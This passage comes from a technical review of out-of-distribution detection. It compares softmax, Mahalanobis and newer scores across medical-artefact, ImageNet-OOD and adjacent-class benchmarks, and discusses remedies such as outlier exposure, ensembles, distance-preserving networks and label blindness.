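For a ResNet-18, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points from similar to dissimilar artefacts for representation-based methods, but by only 1.5 points for what Anthony and colleagues call confidence-based methods, which use the output or the last hidden layer. The smaller drop is weak evidence in favour of the softmax, because MSP's AUROC was already low on similar artefacts.

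| Network and score | Similar ink | Dissimilar ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MSP | 0.70 | 0.69 | about 0.58 | about 0.56 |
| ResNet-18, Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| VGG16, MSP | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| VGG16, Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ViT-B/32, MSP | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| ViT-B/32, Mahalanobis | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

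On charts, MSP was close to chance for both colour groups, and on VGG16, an older convolutional network, it was below chance. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell more than MSP's when the ink changed colour, but on ViT-B/32 it was still at least as high as MSP's for dissimilar ink. On the two convolutional networks, MSP did better on dissimilar ink. A stricter threshold doesn't fix MSP either. When Anthony and colleagues set it to accept only 80% of ordinary photographs, MSP on the ResNet-18 still accepted 52% of those with ink and 73% to 75% of those with charts, compared with the 80% that random guessing would accept.

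The comparison favours the Mahalanobis score because Anthony and colleagues used the test results to choose the best layer for each kind of artefact, whereas MSP has no such setting. The choice of layer strongly affects detection, and at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

### Recoloured charts and darkened hearts

Photographs with red charts might differ from those with blue charts in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues changed only the colour of the charts. Turning the similar charts black lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938. Giving the dissimilar charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Colour therefore has its own effect, though a small one for this score and these charts.

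In a second experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright in chest X-rays, and added small squares covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% as the squares went from bright to dark. They then reduced the brightness of the heart to a third in every training image and trained new networks. With these networks, dark squares were easier to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.3% as the squares went from dark to bright.

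This reversal is the best evidence that the training images determine which artefacts a detector misses. It is weaker evidence that the classifier's reliance on the heart is responsible, because darkening the hearts also changed the images. Training two networks on the same X-rays for different tasks would separate the two explanations. Reliance may not fully explain the failures, since two detectors trained separately from the lesion classifier, Deep SVDD and Foreign Patch Interpolation, also did worse on dissimilar colours.

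Some of the samples are also very small. Only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 with purple and 839 with black. The difference between red and green ink was highly significant across 25 trained networks, but all 25 were tested on the same few photographs, so the result provides little evidence about other red marks. The charts provide stronger evidence because each group has hundreds of photographs, and the differences there were mostly smaller.

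The industrial tests are smaller still. Anthony and colleagues had eight pictures of metal nuts with black ink and eight with blue. MSP's AUROC was 0.588 for the ink colour they treat as similar to the nut's and 0.453 for the other. However, their supplementary material labels blue as the similar colour in one place and black in another, and both inks are almost equally far from the nut's colour. On pills, MSP's AUROC was 0.78 for both colours.

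### Why the representation-based scores lose more

Anthony and colleagues suggest that changes in an artefact's colour move the representation mainly along directions in which the training images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives those directions little weight, so a large change in colour can score like ordinary variation. In one layer of a ResNet-18, directions with more variance tended to separate similar from dissimilar artefacts better, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

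They tested the idea by removing the five directions that best separated the two groups of charts, then running the detectors on ink. The gap between similar and dissimilar ink narrowed for several representation-based methods, though not for all. Finding the directions required labelled examples of artefacts in both colour groups, which a hospital may not have. Randomly varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, narrowing the gap for some methods and widening it for others. Strong variation also lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

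This account concerns information that is in the representation but gets little weight in the score. It doesn't explain why MSP did so poorly on every colour. One possible reason is that the networks ignored the artefacts. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the output, did concentrate on the lesion in the examples Anthony and colleagues show.

However, the classifier does seem to respond to ink. Its accuracy was 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink than on ordinary ones, and 9 points lower with black ink. Unless the inked photographs show harder lesions, the ink must have changed the logits enough to alter many predictions. MSP would still miss the change if the network was about as confident in its new answers as in its old ones.

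## How much of the error can be removed

A detector can miss an OOD input because the network has discarded the information that distinguishes it, or because the score makes poor use of information the representation still holds. Pearce and colleagues attributed most of their softmax score's error to overlap between in-distribution and OOD inputs in the representation, which a better scoring formula cannot remove.

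### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Li and colleagues, whose car-and-truck network classified dogs as trucks, argue that better formulas will not solve the problem because these detectors measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. A logit-based score measures label uncertainty (which known class fits the input), while OOD detection is about membership uncertainty (whether the input came from the training distribution).

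A photograph can clearly belong to the training distribution and still have high label uncertainty. Many ImageNet-1K pictures show objects from several of the thousand classes, and networks' predictions were much less certain for these than for other ID pictures. When Li and colleagues used only such pictures as ID inputs and ImageNet-OOD as OOD inputs, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

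The opposite case is an OOD input with low label uncertainty. ImageNet networks were as confident on photographs from the "striped" class of a texture collection as on ordinary ID images, and detection was close to chance.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They tested BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar data was 96.3%, but on sentence pairs drawn from image captions, FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for the four scores tested, no better than guessing. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, it was between 82.6% and 88.4%. The caption pairs have the same three labels as the training data, though, so BART's confidence on them may often be justified, which makes them a weak example of a harmful failure.

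A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful, because the two kinds of uncertainty are often correlated. But the mismatch explains why a perfectly calibrated classifier, whose confidence always matches its accuracy on familiar data, could still be a poor detector.

### A classifier that has seen the answers

To find out how much information the representation holds, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that tells ID representations from OOD ones. They trained one for each combination of four ImageNet-1K models (two ResNets and two vision transformers) and three OOD collections (ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals), then tested it on held-out examples. A real detector doesn't have these OOD examples to learn from.

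They call the oracle's remaining error, one minus its AUROC, irreducible. This error was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD for the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2 trained on 142 million images.

"Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that other methods find. Suppose the representation is (c, s), the colour and shape of the earlier example. The training pictures lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Red squares and blue circles, in equal numbers, lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any weighted sum of c and s has an AUROC of 0.5, but a nearest-neighbour score separates the two groups perfectly. A nonlinear oracle might therefore do better than Li and colleagues' linear one, and an earlier layer might hold information that the last layer has lost. The oracle can also overestimate how well new classes can be detected, since it may distinguish collections by how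 they were photographed instead of by what they show.

The cat-and-dog case, where the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, needs similar caution. The plot that shows the representations of dogs almost entirely overlapping those of cats covers only two of the 512 directions, the two in which the representations vary most.

### Information that the score does not use

Li and colleagues also measured how much error comes from directions of the representation that are irrelevant to the shift. They kept only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of the combined ID and OOD representations, whichever number worked best. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

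A calculation shows why irrelevant directions make detection so much worse. Suppose a representation has 100 independent units, each with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs differ only in having one unit raised by 3. A score that uses only that unit has an AUROC of 0.98. The Mahalanobis score for a single class adds up the squared deviations of all 100 units. The shift increases that sum by 9 on average, but the sum's standard deviation among familiar inputs is already about 14. The AUROC is therefore only about 0.67, and with 512 units it would be about 0.58.

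Nobody can pick the right unit without knowing what the OOD inputs look like, and a choice that works for one kind of OOD input does not reliably work for another. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that most improved detection on ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures, plants and animals.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap on other data. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples reached an AUROC of 0.953. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores reached 0.635 on the same representation. Most of the error in that case came from poor use of the information in the representation.

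The gap was smaller in most of Balachandran's other tests, which covered images, text and documents. It was 0.001 for house numbers on a CIFAR-10 network, mostly between 0.02 and 0.10 for near OOD inputs, and 0.287 for a withheld newsgroup about Mac hardware. The supervised classifier in these tests used 77 numbers describing how the network responds when parts of it are disturbed. In one variant it did worse than the Mahalanobis score on the ordinary representation, 0.918 against 0.940, so supervision does not guarantee the best result.

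Some apparent error comes from the test. In Balachandran's study, a detector initially had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance. The benchmark counted memos as OOD, although the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

Some of the error can be removed without OOD examples. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier reduced each representation to the directions in which the training data vary most before computing a score. On convolutional networks, using one filter for all classes improved detectors broadly, while fine-tuned vision transformers did better with a separate filter for each predicted class. The method could also discard information a detector needs, because it removes low-variance directions like those that held domain information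 in single-domain networks.

They also predicted which detectors would suit a network from the geometry of its training representations, such as how tightly each class clusters. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. If we take the best detector from each shortlist it produced, the shortfall from the best available detector was 55% to 80% smaller than with the strongest single choice, though a user would still have to identify which shortlisted detector was best.

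A more accurate model of the training data does not necessarily improve detection. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID values are normally distributed around 0 and OOD values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each value by its true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.86, because very low values score as poorly as very high ones. Treating lower values as more familiar gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing that the OOD values are higher. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect on ImageNet, where replacing the Mahalanobis score's covariance matrix with a cruder one worsened the fit to the training data but improved detection of ImageNet-OOD.

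### What newer scores improve

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to test how well detectors recognize new classes when as little else as possible changes. They took the images from ImageNet-21K and chose the classes by hand to exclude any that overlapped with ImageNet-1K in meaning or appearance. The table compares AUROC, averaged over 13 convolutional networks, on ImageNet-OOD and the older OpenImage-O. ViM combines the logits with the residual score described earlier.

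| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 |

ASH scored 5.5 points higher than MSP on the older collection but slightly lower on ImageNet-OOD. None of the eight alternatives that Yang and colleagues tested scored even one point higher than MSP on ImageNet-OOD.

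Even the maximum logit's small gain came from giving higher ranks to ID pictures that the network had misclassified, not from recognising new classes. It ranked the ImageNet-OOD pictures almost exactly as MSP did. Ranking the misclassified pictures higher helps if the detector only has to flag new classes, but MSP is better if the detector should also catch the classifier's mistakes. On that task, MSP had an AUROC of 0.869, against 0.841 for the maximum logit.

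The newer scores reacted more strongly to covariate shifts. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which left the network's prediction unchanged and its confidence at 98%. ViM and ReAct both ranked the photograph above 99% of ImageNet-OOD before the zoom, but above only about 61% afterwards.

They also tried the detectors on ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar data, so a detector should do no better or worse than chance. On ImageNet-OOD the detectors were close to chance, but tended to flag blurred pictures and accept noisy ones. Some of their success on benchmarks with a visible change of style may therefore come from image properties that affect the output of any network, even an untrained one.

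### Larger networks and broader pretraining

Better formulas help so little with new classes that most other remedies change what the network learns. Pretraining on more varied images gives the network more features, including some that its final task does not need. Li and colleagues report a substantial gain, and the table compares FPR@95 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and the largest DINOv2 model.

| OOD inputs and score | ResNet-50 | Largest DINOv2 |
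|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD, MSP | 77.4% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | 80.4% | 44.8% |
| Textures, MSP | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| Textures, maximum logit | 54.4% | 34.4% |

Accepting 45% of new classes is still a high error rate for a network of that size. The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell only slowly with scale, and the best ordinary detector did much worse than the oracle at every size. Larger networks still had both problems, but less severely.

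Some of the gains from pretraining also come from having seen the test classes. Across 54 networks, the AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD rose almost in line with classification accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, after which the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, did markedly better than others of similar accuracy. It makes sense to include new classes in pretraining when they can be guessed in advance, but the result is little evidence about classes nobody anticipated. The DINOv2 filter for single-domain classifiers had a similar limit, since it caught unrelated images but barely affected the detection of withheld classes.

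### Outlier exposure and an "unknown" class

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, trains the classifier on a second collection of pictures that belong to none of its classes. The loss has two parts:

L = (cross-entropy on ID pictures) + α · (cross-entropy between the outputs on outliers and equal class probabilities),

where α sets the weight of the second part. A related method adds an extra class, "unknown", and trains the network to put the outliers there.

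Both methods can train a network to use a feature it would otherwise ignore. If the outliers include red squares, the colour network must use shape to do well on both parts of the loss, because colour alone gives red squares and red circles the same output. If the outliers are all grey, colour is still enough, and the network still fails to detect red squares.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what such methods would learn with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Let q be the probability that an input is ID rather than one of the training outliers, and let m be the largest class probability given that it is ID. For K classes, the scores are

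- unknown class, using one minus its probability: q
- outlier exposure, using MSP: q(m − 1/K) + 1/K.

After fine-tuning on outliers, the energy score also ranks inputs by q. In the experiments, the methods performed similarly when trained the same way.

The term m makes the score depend on label uncertainty again. Suppose a network has ten classes, and an ambiguous ID picture has q = 0.95 and m = 0.5. Outlier exposure with MSP gives it a score of 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.48. An OOD picture with q = 0.6 and m = 0.99 gets 0.634, so the detector ranks it as more familiar. Ranking by q alone would put the two in the right order. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a score using m depends less on which outliers were used in training, which helps when the real OOD inputs differ from those outliers.

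Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 network, using pictures from larger datasets related to Tiny ImageNet as outliers. Detection improved for most new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like those outliers. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on corrupted pictures and on pictures of the same classes from other datasets, and it also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Training a network to give low confidence on unusual pictures may also lower its confidence on unusual pictures of classes it was trained to recognize.

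Their test of the extra class used only two known classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The test is deliberately hard because it has so few classes, and a broad collection of outliers should cover more cases. Still, it shows that a network trained with an "unknown" class won't necessarily apply that label to everything unfamiliar.

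### Bayesian and ensemble uncertainty

Bayesian methods keep many possible networks, weighted by how well each explains the training data, and ensembles approximate this with a handful. For a given input, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks.

The second part, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data to settle which network is right. Averaging the colour network and the mixed network shows why measuring it might help. Both give class A a probability of 0.9975 on a red circle, so they do not disagree. On a red square, the colour network still gives 0.9975 but the mixed network gives 0.5. Their disagreement is 0.30 bits, so the pair detects a change that the colour network alone would miss.

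Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data grow, although OOD inputs do not become rarer. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to fixed ImageNet features, with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. As they added training data, detection performance fell toward that of a single ordinary network.

Their argument assumes that enough data will single out one network. This is reasonable for a linear layer on fixed features, but it may fail when several features predict the label equally well. More red circles and blue squares cannot distinguish the colour network from the mixed network, so a Bayesian average that includes both would remain uncertain about red squares however many of these examples were added. In practice, it is difficult to include both because simplicity bias can lead every member of an ensemble to the same feature.

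### Networks built to preserve distances

Another approach tries to stop the encoder from mapping different inputs to the same point. Three well-known methods of this kind are DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty). They encourage a representation that satisfies

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

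for some positive constants a and b. The left-hand inequality would rule out exact feature overlap.

DUQ penalises the network when its output responds too weakly or too strongly to small changes in the input. SNGP and DDU limit how far each layer can stretch its input, and use skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. If such a layer computes x + g(x), and g(x) changes by at most half as much as x, the layer can shrink the distance between two inputs by at most half. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such layers could shrink that distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

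A softmax on top of this representation could still ignore the preserved feature. The three methods therefore use distances to class centres, a final layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, or the estimated density of the representation.

The inequality cannot hold for every pair of possible images if the representation has fewer dimensions than the input. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and any continuous function that maps all such images to 512 numbers must give some different images the same representation. At best, the methods can preserve distances among the images that matter.

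Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of which changes matter. Brightening every colour value of a 32 × 32 picture by a tenth of its range moves the picture by 5.5 units, and turning a 3 × 3 patch from black to white moves it by 5.2. The first change is harmless, while the second could be an ink mark. If the network preserves both, the detector still has to distinguish them, which is the problem of irrelevant directions again. Preserving distance helps prevent the network from losing information but does little to make the detector use that information well.

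### Training for more features

Training can push the network to learn more of the features that might matter without making it preserve everything. A harder task does this indirectly. For example, adding training classes improved Dietterich and Guyer's maximum-logit detector. Yang and colleagues use teacher-guided training, which makes a ResNet reproduce part of DINOv2's representation. Nuisance-randomised training instead stops one known shortcut from predicting the label.

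Learning more features does not always improve detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments by Harun and colleagues that controlled how tightly the training representations cluster by class. Tighter clusters, which leave less room for other features, improved OOD detection but reduced accuracy on shifted data. An unfamiliar input may stand out more when familiar inputs occupy little space, provided the encoder does not map it into one of the clusters.

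Someone also has to choose the extra features. The missing feature was shape for the colour network, but it might be texture, size or position in another application. Training without labels might avoid this choice, because the classes would no longer determine what the network learns.

### Label blindness

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) argue in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that training without labels can cause a similar problem. The network still has a training task, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated, and it may ignore features that the task does not need. If those features are the ones that define the classes, the detector cannot recognise a new class, a failure they call label blindness.

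Their theorem resembles the one on domain feature collapse, with the roles reversed. The input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task depends only on x₁, and the class labels only on x₂. Suppose the representation h keeps everything the task needs and, subject to that, as little else as possible. Then

I(x₂; h) = 0,

so h contains no information about the class. Choosing which classes to train on cannot change this. Selecting pictures by x₂ leaves the distribution of x₁ as it was, because the two parts are independent.

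For example, suppose the network's task can be solved from colour alone, and the pictures show shapes that come in every colour. The ideal representation then records colour but not shape. A detector that uses this representation could not distinguish a triangle from the training pictures, even if they all showed circles and squares.

Like the theorem on domain features, this one describes an extreme case. Yang and colleagues again use Fano's inequality to extend it, showing that when h contains only a little information about the classes, any method of predicting them from h must still have a high error rate.

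Common benchmarks can hide this weakness because their OOD images also differ from the training data in ways unrelated to class. Yang and colleagues therefore propose an adjacent-OOD test. They train on a random three quarters of a dataset's classes and use the remaining quarter as OOD inputs, repeating this with three random splits. They chose datasets whose classes look alike: seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes.

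They compared MSP on a supervised ResNet-50 with several alternatives. SimCLR trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture, and rotation training trains it to predict how a picture has been rotated. The diffusion method hides parts of a picture, fills them in with a generative model trained on the ID data, and measures how much the result differs from the original. CLIPN builds on a model trained on pictures and their captions, and needs no training on the ID data. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

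| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, MSP | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbour | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion, perceptual distance | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, MSP | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 |
| CLIPN, best of its three scores | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

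On faces and cars, the methods trained without labels or captions were close to chance. The same kind of SimCLR detector had an AUROC of 0.997 when the ID data were faces and the OOD inputs came from CIFAR-10, so a detector can do very well on unrelated pictures and still miss most new expressions. The gap between SimCLR and supervised detection was smaller where classes look less alike. With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 classes withheld, SimCLR's nearest-neighbour score reached 0.776, compared with 0.853 for supervised MSP.

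CLIPN is only partly an exception, because captions can act as labels. Its pretraining captions often name car models and dishes, and it did well on both. But pictures captioned "angry" often show something other than a face, in one case a fist.

These results fit the theorem but do not establish that the representations had lost the class features. The SimCLR detectors use distances, which Li and colleagues' experiments show can do very badly even when the information is present. Training a linear classifier to recognise expressions from SimCLR's representation would be a more direct test. Yang and colleagues show a heat map in which a SimCLR network responds little to the eyebrows and mouth, but that is one example. Training with labels did not solve the problem either, since supervised MSP was far from reliable on all three datasets.

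A more general limit applies to compressed representations. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Federici and colleagues showing that if one representation holds less information about the input than another, some labelling can be predicted from the fuller representation but not from the reduced one. This holds with or without labels in training. Any network that compresses its input will therefore be unable to make some possible distinction, although the theorem does not establish whether that distinction will ever matter.

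Collecting more data reduces the risk but does not remove it. For example, medical scans collected today cannot include a disease that first appears next year. Yang and colleagues note that the remaining risk may be acceptable if the system only has to detect that a patient is ill, because a new disease mistaken for a known one is still detected as an illness. If the system also chooses the treatment, the same mistake could cause serious harm.
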